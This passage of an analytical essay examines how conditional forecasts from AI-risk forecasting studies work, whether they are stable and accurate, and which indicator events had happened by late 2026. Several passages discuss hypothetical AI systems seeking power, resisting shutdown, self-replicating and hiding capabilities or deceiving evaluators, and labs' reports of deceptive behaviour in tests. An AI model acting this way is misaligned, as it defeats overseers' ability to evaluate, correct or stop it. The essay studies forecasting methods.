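| Value of information | 0.03 | 0.99 |

For the 2030 questions, first-round scores barely predicted second-round scores. Every superforecaster gave the question about deep learning revenue a zero in the first round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the next round.

The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because one person gave the question about a million deaths a very high score both times, and a single extreme value can produce a high correlation almost by itself. For the four later questions that scored below 1%, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. Still, five of the eight superforecasters had individual correlations of at least 0.9 on the later questions, so some of the stability is real.

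Spending more time on a question can reverse the answer. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have moved to 37% after two escalating AI disasters. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below the group's usual forecast. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

Random error also tends to make questions look more informative than they are. Value of information can't be negative, so if the answer to a question wouldn't change someone's true forecast at all, an error in either direction gives the question a positive score. Researchers looking for a premise that a forecast depends on should ask about it again a few weeks later, and take it seriously only if the person gives roughly the same answer.

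Predicting what someone else will find informative is even harder. Five colleagues stood in for the concerned experts, and on the 2030 questions they did worse than chance, with ratings that had a strong negative correlation with the scores the experts later gave. The stand-ins did moderately well on the later questions. They may have misunderstood the experts, but the experts' answers may also have been too noisy for anyone to predict. Only four to six experts rated each question, and none of them rated it twice.

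### Are conditional forecasts accurate?

Even a stable, consistent forecast can be wrong. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions settled within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a forecasting competition in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2023 about the year 2100 has a horizon about 130 times as long.

Another problem with conditional forecasts is that only one of the two cases ever happens. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind on five US indicators: Covid deaths, GDP, the S&P 500, employment among people of prime working age, and the country's rank in the World Happiness Report. Between August and November 2020, forecasters predicted each indicator's value at the end of 2022 and 2024, once assuming that Donald Trump won the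 2020 election and once assuming that he didn't.

Because Trump lost, nobody can score the forecasts conditional on his winning, or the predicted difference between the two cases. That difference is what makes a question a crux. A forecaster who understood the American economy well could have made accurate forecasts for a Trump loss and still been completely wrong about how much the election mattered.

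Researchers can partly get around this by using many questions that resolve quickly. If forecasters give both conditional forecasts for hundreds of events, C will happen in some cases and not in others, and researchers can check whether the forecasts are accurate on average in each group. Sports are convenient because results arrive within hours. McCaslin and colleagues mention that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, but they don't report its results. Randomized trials would allow an even better test, because some people receive the treatment and others don't, so the difference between the groups directly measures the effect.

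Language models could make such tests much larger. A model can forecast both cases for thousands of events that happened after its training data ends. Researchers would have to keep it from finding the results online, and success on questions about the next month wouldn't be much evidence that its forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

Some of the value of conditional forecasts doesn't depend on their accuracy. According to *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, one reason for interest in them is that they make people's vague models easier for others to read. If A says that the failure of the shutdown belief would raise the forecast from 0.13% to 67%, a critic can see which belief to challenge, even if the right figure is 20%. But this works only if A would really change the forecast by roughly that much.

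Rosenberg and colleagues' study provides a little evidence on whether people change their minds as they say they will. The concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference. Their median forecast of catastrophe was 21% whether or not the US government required testing of AI systems. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of growing attention to AI risk, one by half. The researchers think this seems inconsistent. The participants may have been reacting to a broader change in attitudes that no single policy question covered. If so, the survey left out something that could halve a forecast.

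## Which premises can these questions not reach?

Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts could miss the premise that a low forecast depends on. A forecasting question has to be about an event that people can date and check, but some premises are rules for weighing evidence, which no single event can settle. Other premises are hard to observe, so researchers ask about a stand-in. A premise can also go undetected when a second premise blocks the same routes to catastrophe. Finally, forecasters don't always know which premises their forecasts depend on.

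In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, Wesley, a concerned participant, had a call with Blake, a skeptic. When a moderator asked for possible cruxes at the end of the call, Wesley said that "most of the disagreements here are not resolvable by forecasts".

### Rules for weighing evidence

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the groups disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The extraordinary claim could be that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity will keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

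Both sides cited history. Blake listed earlier alarms that came to little, including the "population bomb", a scare over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug, and argued that many people had also found those theories well reasoned at the time. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived, and Wesley mentioned the other human species that disappeared after ours emerged.

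The skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Gus had followed the argument that AI systems will tend to seek power, but had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very skeptical of them. Blake quoted a researcher who said that most fields can check their theories by observation or with mathematics that captures the problem, but that the study of AI risk can do neither.

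A rule like this can explain an entire disagreement. Suppose two forecasters read the same long argument that AI will cause extinction. They agree that extinction is 80% likely if the argument is sound, and neither sees any other source of risk. One thinks arguments of this kind are sound one time in a thousand, and the other thinks one time in four. Their forecasts are then 0.08% and 20%, about as far apart as those of the two groups in the study.

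The first forecaster's distrust of such arguments is a common-mode defeater, and the forecast depends on it as much as forecaster A's depends on the shutdown belief. But it is hard to name an event before 2030 that would show this distrust to be wrong. If one long argument about AI turned out to be right, the forecaster could reasonably call it the one in a thousand that is.

Someone could instead collect past arguments of this kind and count how many turned out to be right. The result would depend heavily on whether the collection looked more like Blake's list or Wesley's. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether the two groups differ in the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Their approach seems more promising, because it would test the rule on questions that already have answers.

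A rule that works for ordinary forecasts might fail for AI. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* ranks phenomena by predictability. Those that science understands well are at the top, and elections and economic indicators are in the middle. Emerging technologies are at the bottom, where experts disagree about what causes what as well as about the probabilities. Most forecasting records come from the middle of this ranking.

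Wesley then described an imaginary case. Suppose an alien species, far more intelligent than people and indifferent to them, appeared on Earth and wanted an atmosphere that people couldn't breathe. Would Blake still expect humanity to survive because it is hard to kill? If so, they disagreed about human resilience. If not, they disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens, or whether it would arrive this century. Blake said only that they didn't discount either scenario.

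Using an imaginary case was still a good idea. It can isolate a premise that isn't tied to a date, because nobody has to wait for the case to happen. Wesley might have learned more by asking Blake for a probability.

### Whom people trust

Each group's best question about events before 2030 is whether its own peers would change their minds, which depends on whom people trust. The skeptics' second-best question, about technology that could cause extinction, also depends on trust because a panel of top superforecasters would decide the answer.

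Rosenberg and colleagues favor an informational reading, in which the peers' change of mind matters because it suggests new evidence. They also consider a social reading, in which people simply defer to their peers, and they leave separating the two to future work.

The numbers fit the informational reading fairly well. The median superforecaster's forecast in the 2022 tournament would have to rise 13-fold to reach the question's threshold of 5%, and the median skeptic's forecast would then rise tenfold, to 1%. The skeptics apparently expected to remain well below their peers but to find the new evidence about as persuasive as their peers would. However, this comparison combines medians from different people, and the two studies define the outcome slightly differently.

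Researchers could separate the readings by asking skeptics for their forecasts in two more hypothetical cases. In the first, their peers become worried, but the reasons they publish contain nothing new. In the second, striking new evidence appears and their peers ignore it. Skeptics who defer to their peers would change their forecasts mainly in the first case, and those who follow the evidence would do so mainly in the second.

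On either reading, the peer question doesn't identify a premise, since superforecasters could become worried for almost any reason. To find the premise, an interviewer would have to ask what the other superforecasters must have learned to become worried.

The question is also partly circular, because most of the skeptics were superforecasters from the same tournament and so were forecasting the views of a group that included themselves. If every member waited for the others to become worried, the group's median forecast would never change.

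Trust can even determine how people answer a question that seems to be about technology. One question was whether a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group would accept a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If the panel did, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' median wouldn't change. The skeptics may not have trusted their opponents' experts to recognize a solution, so this result doesn't show that they think alignment is irrelevant.

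Rosenberg and colleagues treat the lack of trust between the groups as evidence that the two sides disagree about more than facts, since people who differ only on facts should respond to new ones. That is plausible, but the researchers also point out that reading and discussion gave participants few new facts about the future of AI, which weakens the argument.

### Stand-ins for a premise

"AI systems won't seek power" is a premise about AI systems in general, including ones that don't exist yet. A forecasting question has to replace it with something people can check, and the replacement may be much less important than the premise.

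Both groups thought it mattered whether instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to seek resources and resist shutdown. But the two questions that tested this most directly had no value for the median member of either group.

The first question was whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models doing this in different areas. Despite the zero scores, participants disagreed somewhat about what such papers would mean. If they appeared, four of the ten skeptics who answered would become more worried and none less. Three of the eight concerned participants would become less worried and none more, perhaps because published examples would mean that researchers were catching the problem early. Wesley objected that everything depended on who judged the demonstrations, and called their own forecast "essentially meaningless".

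The second question was whether at least 40% of an imagined panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek things like resources and self-preservation, potentially without limit. If so, five of the eleven skeptics would become more worried, and the other six wouldn't change their forecasts. Of the five concerned participants who answered, one would become more worried, one would become less worried, and three would become neither more nor less worried. Someone could think the idea is decisive but give no weight to the panel's opinion of it.

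The question about evaluators did better, but its criteria are loose. To show that it can replicate, a system only has to produce detailed, workable plans for copying itself. The tests can take place in a close simulation of the real world, and the evaluators set their own standards for what counts as effective.

A reader of the study couldn't tell how hard avoiding shutdown was meant to be. A system might qualify by renting space from several cloud companies, so that when one copy is shut down, the others start replacements. Or it might have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The reader thought breaking in would be much harder for the most advanced models, which need specialized hardware, and would take a team of human engineers.

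Participants filled these gaps differently. Blake, who gave the finding a 15% chance, read the question as largely about whether evaluators could pressure a model into worrying behavior. Blake would have given a far lower probability if the question had required a model to behave this way unprompted in the real world. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that a model met the criteria.

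Ume, a concerned participant, forecast a 60% chance of catastrophe but, unusually, would lower it to 3% after a positive finding. Ume reasoned that a system capable of surviving in the wild would probably reveal this to evaluators only if it was aligned, since a misaligned system would be foolish to do so. Ume's answer therefore mostly reflects a view about which systems would pass such a test, rather than about how dangerous power-seeking would be.

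Loose criteria can also make a premise look minor when the forecast depends heavily on it. Suppose researchers use the evaluators' finding to test A's shutdown belief. The finding has a 60% chance of appearing if the belief is false, and still has a 10% chance if the belief is true, because a weak system might technically meet the criteria. A positive finding then raises the chance that the belief is false from 0.2% to only about 1.2%, and A's forecast from 0.13% to 0.8%.

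That is a sixfold rise, although the premise would produce a 500-fold rise. From this question alone, A looks more like forecaster B, whose forecast rises by a factor of 3.5 when one of five conditions comes true. Stricter criteria would help, because a positive finding that had only a 1% chance of appearing when the belief was true would raise A's forecast to about 7%.

One of the study's moderators tried to write a better question for Blake. The question was whether, by 2030, an AI given a harmless task, such as booking a table for dinner, would try to copy itself widely, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Blake called this only "somewhat useful", because they already found some risk of this kind plausible and thought a limited incident might lead people to take precautions. Real physical harm would change Blake's forecast a little, and continuing or escalating harm would change it more,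 but not radically, because extinction within 77 years still seemed such a high bar.

### When one premise hides another

Blake's answer is what we would expect from someone with a second defeater. If either of two premises is enough to rule out catastrophe, losing one leaves the other in place.

A hypothetical forecaster, E, thinks catastrophe will happen if and only if AI seeks power and people are unable to stop it. E gives each condition a 3% chance and treats them as independent, so E's forecast is 3% × 3%, or 0.09%.

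Another forecaster, F, thinks the two failures would happen together or not at all, and gives a 3% chance to both and 97% to neither. F also believes that enough people would survive in remote places to prevent catastrophe, and gives that belief a 3% chance of being wrong. F's forecast is also 0.09%.

| What people learn | E's forecast | F's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.09% | 0.09% |
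| AI seeks power | 3% | 3% |
| People can't stop it | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 100% | 3% |

E and F give identical answers when asked about one failure at a time, so every score based on those answers is also identical. Each question has a POM VOI of about 44% for both. Only a question about the two failures together shows that E has no objections left while F still does.

A single failure matters to E, since it raises the forecast 33-fold. But a concerned participant whose forecast is 20% might spend weeks convincing E that AI will seek power, see E move only to 3%, and conclude that the argument was a side issue. If E then says that people would stop such a system anyway, the reply can look like an excuse made up on the spot, though E may have believed it all along.

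The effect is stronger when the evidence is inconclusive. If a finding raised the chance that AI will seek power from 3% to 20%, E's forecast would rise only to 0.6%. If a second, equally strong finding then showed that people might be unable to stop it, the forecast would rise to 4%. Neither finding would look alarming alone, but together they would raise the forecast 44-fold.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several events at once, and they say they don't know how participants would react to multiple surprises. The superforecasters' survey of sixteen scenarios did ask for such forecasts, but it covered only four events. The skeptics' median forecast stayed at 1.5% or less when they assumed that any single event had happened before 2030. This result is consistent with people like E, who have two strong defeaters, and with people like B, who have five weak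 ones.

Asking about every combination isn't practical. The study's 37 questions make 666 pairs, which would take each participant 111 hours at ten minutes a pair. A quicker method is to ask which premise keeps the forecast low, ask for a new forecast supposing that premise is false, and repeat until the forecast is high. This would take one step for A, two for E and five for B. The tree interviews worked somewhat like this, but their dates and the 10% rule would have excluded many of the premises that matter most to people with low forecasts.

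### Reasons people don't know they have

This method still relies on people to name what keeps their forecasts low, and they may be wrong about that. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, don't notice their own response, or notice both but miss the connection.

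Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by judging which causes seem plausible. Their explanations would therefore tend to be right only when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible.

Suppose a forecaster chose 0.1% mainly because they always give that number to things that sound like science fiction. When asked for a reason, they say that killing everyone would be very hard. This is a sensible argument and they sincerely believe it, but it had little to do with their choice.

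Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed one of those studies and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They suggested investigating when people have this access instead of whether they have it. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no empirical research program was continuing its work.

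The accuracy of people's accounts of their thinking seems to depend on when they give them. In a comparison of ways to collect such accounts, people who gave them after finishing a task forgot or made up a substantial amount in every task tested. This is a reason for caution about the survey at the end of Rosenberg and colleagues' study, in which skeptics gave their main disagreements with the other side after eight weeks of debate. The reasons they wrote alongside their forecasts may be somewhat more reliable.

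Conditional questions partly avoid the problem because they don't require people to explain anything. If the forecaster at 0.1% is asked to suppose that killing everyone would be easy, and still says 0.1%, then the stated reason wasn't supporting the forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that such questions could draw out knowledge that experts have trouble expressing. It compares experts to farmers, who understand agriculture much better than traders do but don't seem to trade crop futures any better.

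Conditional forecasts don't completely remove this problem. Forecasters only imagine a change and predict their own response, whereas researchers in a psychology experiment make the change and watch how people respond. The forecasters may therefore rely on the same mistaken theory about themselves.

A better test would use evidence that already exists. Researchers could ask skeptics how much a particular result would change their forecasts, show the result to a randomly chosen half, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. This would work only for premises on which someone has evidence the skeptics haven't seen.

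Some influences on a forecast may not be premises. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics tended to spend longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. The researchers also list professional training and social incentives as possible influences. If a forecaster's number is low partly because of a cautious temperament, no event can be used as C to test that influence.

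## Have the indicator events begun to happen, and did forecasters move?

A skeptic who says that some event would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% is predicting their own future opinion. If the event happens, researchers can ask for a new forecast and see whether the prediction was right. Most of the 2023 questions have deadlines around 2030, but AI has already met the criteria for one of them. That question is a poor test, because the median skeptic had expected a positive answer to barely change their forecast.

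### Where the questions stand

The table covers five of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues asked. Each forecast of catastrophe is the group's median if the event happens, followed in parentheses by the median if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Status in December 2026 | Skeptics' P(C) | Skeptics' forecast | Concerned P(C) | Concerned forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Met | 20% | 0.12% (0.10%) | 10% | 20% (23.8%) |
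| Developers disable a power-seeking AI | Arguable | 5% | 0.20% (0.12%) | 30% | 30% (17.8%) |
| US government requires testing before deployment | Arguable | 10% | 0.10% (0.10%) | 80% | 21% (21%) |
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Open | 1% | 1% (0.10%) | 25% | 25% (22.8%) |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Open until a survey in 2030 | 5% | 1% (0.02%) | 30% | 28% (16.7%) |

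The mathematics question requires an AI system to be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's list, or one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. An AI counts as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judge that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can "blow up", with an infinitesimal part of the fluid flowing infinitely fast. Another model spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. On November 20, the mathematician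 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

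People contributed a good deal to both results. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes agents relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, but the agents supplied the one step it still lacked to solve the prize problem. That step is a key piece on any reasonable reading, so the criteria are met even if the panel has quibbles about the Riemann proof.

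The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had. Their forecast was more accurate on this question, though one question is little evidence of anyone's skill.

The criteria for the shutdown question are loose. Developers must try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $10 million, after it shows any of seven kinds of power-seeking behavior, which range from interfering with weapons to trying to manipulate a person. The shutdown must come after the behavior but needn't be a response to it. Suppose a model tries once to manipulate a tester, and its developer retires it a year later to free up computers. A judge who read the criteria literally could count that as a shutdown, but one who thought the question was about emergencies would not.

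The testing question doesn't specify which AI systems the rule must cover. US regulators already expect the makers of many medical devices that use AI to submit test results before selling the devices, so on the loosest reading the event has happened. The participants presumably meant a broader rule that covers systems like chatbots. The ambiguity matters little here because neither group's median forecast depends on the answer.

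The question about evaluators requires METR, or another project with similar goals, to conclude that state-of-the-art models have all three abilities, so separate demonstrations aren't enough. If projects disagree, a panel determines what most of them believe. The criteria define avoiding shutdown as something a model does outside a controlled environment, but they also allow tests that closely simulate the real world. A simulation that puts nobody in danger could therefore settle the question, even though an alarming incident might not.

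The superforecaster question can't resolve early. It depends on what the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament answer when researchers survey them again in 2030.

### Two questions from the other study

McCaslin and colleagues' question about deep learning revenue can't resolve positively before 2030 either, though it could resolve negatively sooner. Revenue must at least double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to at least one of four named market research firms. That requires average growth of at least 41% a year, or at least an eleven-fold rise overall.

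Uneven growth can make the question resolve "no" even if AI is making a great deal of money. If revenue tripled in one year and then grew by 30% in each of the next two, it would be about five times as high after three years, far ahead of the required pace. But revenue would not have doubled over the last two years, so the question would resolve "no". The superforecasters gave a "yes" a 33% chance and would on average have become 2.5 times as worried if it happened.

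McCaslin and colleagues summarize another of their questions, on deception, as a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that a leading laboratory's AI behaved deceptively. The full criteria can be met in three ways, one of which requires no incident, only a public report by a top laboratory that one of its state-of-the-art systems engaged in deceptive behavior. Developers' published safety assessments have described such behavior in tests, so these criteria are probably met too.

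Most superforecasters probably expected a positive answer to the deception question to change their forecasts very little. They gave it a 32% chance, and their average relative risk was 3.2, compared with 1.1 for the experts, but averages in this study can depend on one person. Across the study's own questions about 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers implied a relative risk between 1 and 1.5. A laboratory's report about behavior in a test is also about the mildest event that could satisfy the criteria.

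### What the mathematics result can test

If the skeptics' median forecast were still 0.12% today, that would hardly confirm their prediction about the mathematics question. The predicted difference between a positive and a negative answer was 0.02 percentage points, and the skeptics' median rose by the same amount during the eight-week project, when none of these events had happened. A survey of eleven people could not separate an effect that small from ordinary drift.

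The result does allow a less direct test. An AI that can settle a Millennium problem is presumably more likely to be able to plan its own replication. So the skeptics should now consider the evaluators' finding, which was one of their red flags, more likely than they did in 2023.

Take someone who held all the skeptics' median forecasts. They gave the finding a 1% chance and would forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe if it came and 0.10% if it didn't. That makes about 0.11% overall. If the proofs raised the chance of the finding to 10%, and nothing else changed, the forecast should be

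0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.10% = 0.19%

That is well above the 0.12% this person predicted for a world in which AI had solved such a problem. To stay at 0.12%, they could put the chance of the finding at no more than about 2.2%. Their answers in 2023 implied that a historic breakthrough in machine reasoning would barely affect the odds of AI learning to survive on its own. Some skeptics may believe that, since proving theorems is very different from evading a shutdown, but others may not have made the connection. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strongly their questions are correlated, but researchers could easily find out by asking the same people about the evaluators' finding again.

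### How the tournament's forecasts held up

The 2022 tournament provides a larger set of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, from September 2025, covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. It scores the 2022 forecasts, so it is evidence about their accuracy, not about whether the forecasters have since changed their minds.

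Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes of three tests of language models and to AI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
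| Score on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes came from rapid improvement in the same kind of system, so together they may favor the experts little more than one of them would alone. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would now be nearly certain that the experts were closer.

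On climate technology, however, the experts' expectations of rapid change made them less accurate than the superforecasters, though both groups were too optimistic. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

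These errors roughly balanced out. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group median was more accurate than the typical individual but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

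The most important result for anyone hoping to settle the argument about extinction is that participants who were more accurate in the short run didn't have systematically higher or lower forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues had asked whether people should trust a group's view of 2100 if it turned out to be right about 2030, and so far the tournament gives no reason to do so.

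This isn't quite a fair test of the idea, though, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. A person's skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little bearing on how well they forecast the risk from misaligned AI. Comparing accuracy on AI questions with forecasts of AI risk would be more relevant, but the evidence would be weak for now because it would rest on a few closely related outcomes.

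More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Sooner is not the same as deadlier

A forecaster who has been badly wrong about the pace of AI ought to revise something, most obviously the date at which they expect powerful AI to arrive. For the skeptics, revising that date need not change the forecast of catastrophe much, because the median skeptic was already 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100.

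If powerful AI arrives earlier, there is more time for things to go wrong before the end of the century. Suppose a skeptic expects it in 2060 and spreads a 0.12% risk evenly over the 40 years that follow. Moving the arrival 30 years earlier, to 2030, gives 70 years of exposure. At the same yearly risk, the forecast rises to 0.21%, which is less than double.

How much a skeptic should revise the risk depends on whether they move the whole schedule forward or decide that everything will happen faster. The median skeptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450. If the whole schedule moves up by 30 years, displacement happens in 2420, still more than three centuries after the deadline for the catastrophe question. If the skeptic instead concludes that change will be ten times as fast as they thought in 2023, the 427 years from 2023 to 2450 shrink to 43, and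 displacement happens around 2066. Anyone whose forecast depends on slow change has then lost that premise and should raise their estimate of the risk by much more than a factor of two.

A forecasting group can announce an earlier date for superhuman AI without its members becoming more worried about extinction, so someone has to ask them about extinction separately. It would also help to ask how long they now expect each later stage to take, since a skeptic who updates only the arrival date may be protecting the rest of the forecast from revision without noticing.

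### Who has moved so far

The published forecasts in the two studies can't show whether forecasters changed their estimates in response to the events of 2026, because Rosenberg's team collected its last forecasts in 2023 and McCaslin's team in the spring of 2024.

Two superforecasters in the tree study raised their forecasts of extinction about fourfold before any of the questions had reached its deadline, yet most of the superforecasters' answers implied a far smaller increase for any single event by 2030.

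Similarly, three of the concerned participants in the other study lowered their forecasts because of policy responses to AI risk, although concerned participants often hadn't expected individual policies to change their forecasts much. These cases involve only five people in all, but the pattern is consistent with forecasters responding more to an accumulation of news than to the kind of single event that makes a good question.

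Repeated surveys are the natural way to investigate this. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy roughly once a month. Monthly forecasts let researchers see whether opinions changed right after an event or had been drifting for a year beforehand. The panel can't show whether the 2023 skeptics moved, because most of them were superforecasters and the panel consists of experts. But researchers could ask members of such a panel how a coming event would change their forecasts, then ask for the forecasts again once it had happened.

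### If the event comes and the forecast stays put

Suppose evaluators report in 2028 that an AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A skeptic who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% had predicted that such a report would raise their forecast to 1%, but when asked again, they say 0.12%. There are at least three explanations for this, with very different implications, so the concerned group could be wrong to call it stubbornness.

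The skeptic may have misstated the conditional forecast. Even an hour is a short time to imagine an unfamiliar future, and the skeptic may have chosen 1% because it felt suitably large. In that case, the finding was never a crux for this person. Repeated answers from before the event would show this if they varied between, say, 0.1% and 2%.

Or the skeptic may have adopted a replacement defeater, a new reason for a low forecast that took over when the old one failed. This differs from a second defeater that was there all along. Forecaster E thought catastrophe required both that AI seek power and that people fail to stop it, and gave each a 3% chance. If E learns that AI does seek power, the forecast should rise from 0.09% to 3%. If E says 0.15% instead, E must now think there is only a 0.15% chance that people would fail to stop it, one twentieth of the earlier figure. The news doesn't support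 that drop, and if E had been using the second defeater honestly, the estimate would have stayed at 3%.

To detect whether people replace one reason for a low forecast with another, researchers need to record before the event how confident people are in each of their reasons and what would keep their forecasts low if the event happened. This extends the rule in Mellers and Kahneman's protocol that an arbiter should write down each side's interpretations in advance. If someone's confidence in another reason jumped after the event without new evidence about it, that would be a sign of replacement. A reason that wasn't on the list would be even more suspicious, although people do sometimes think of good arguments late.

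The third possibility is that the question did not capture the premise behind the skeptic's low forecast. The evaluators' finding might satisfy the criteria even though the system is too clumsy to survive a week outside the laboratory. A skeptic who had pictured something formidable would be right not to change their forecast. To address this, researchers should collect forecasts beforehand for several versions of the event, such as a barely qualifying result, a solid one and a frightening one. People who don't know the skeptic's answers can later judge which version occurred. If it was the barely qualifying result, and the skeptic had said their forecast would be 0.12% in that case, they predicted their own response accurately.

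Other news complicates all three. A forecast made in 2028 reflects everything the forecaster has learned since 2023, and a breakthrough in alignment could offset an alarming finding. Surveying forecasters every month reduces this problem because less happens between surveys. Asking them what they would forecast if the event hadn't occurred also helps, though their answer is another conditional forecast and may be no more reliable than the first.

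Group medians can't show whether individual forecasters moved as they predicted. If the five skeptics with the highest forecasts raise them tenfold and the other six don't change theirs, the median stays the same. Researchers have to compare each person's forecast after the event with that person's earlier prediction.

### The test most likely to arrive

McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether the new forecasts are close to the conditional forecasts in the trees. The skeptics from the other study would be worth surveying again too, but the most likely outcome for most of their questions is uninformative. The skeptics give the evaluators' finding only a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and if it doesn't happen, their median forecast should still be 0.10%.

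The question about superforecasters is much better for this purpose. It has a fixed date, and either answer should change the skeptics' forecast a lot. If the median superforecaster reaches 5%, the median skeptic should rise to 1%. If not, which the skeptics thought 95% likely, the median skeptic should fall to 0.02%, a fifth of the forecast at the start of the project.

No skeptic stated that lower figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it, which makes it a useful prediction to check. If superforecasters remain unworried in 2030 and the skeptics still say 0.1%, then the skeptics' earlier answers greatly exaggerated how much of their risk estimate depended on their peers' opinions, and their apparent best crux was partly an artifact of the arithmetic.

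Follow-up can begin before then, because the mathematics question has resolved, the deception question probably has, and the participants' original answers are on record. A short survey could collect new forecasts of catastrophe, new conditional forecasts for the questions still open, and each person's confidence in the reasons behind their forecast. It should collect these before showing participants their 2023 answers, because people who see them may try to be consistent with them.
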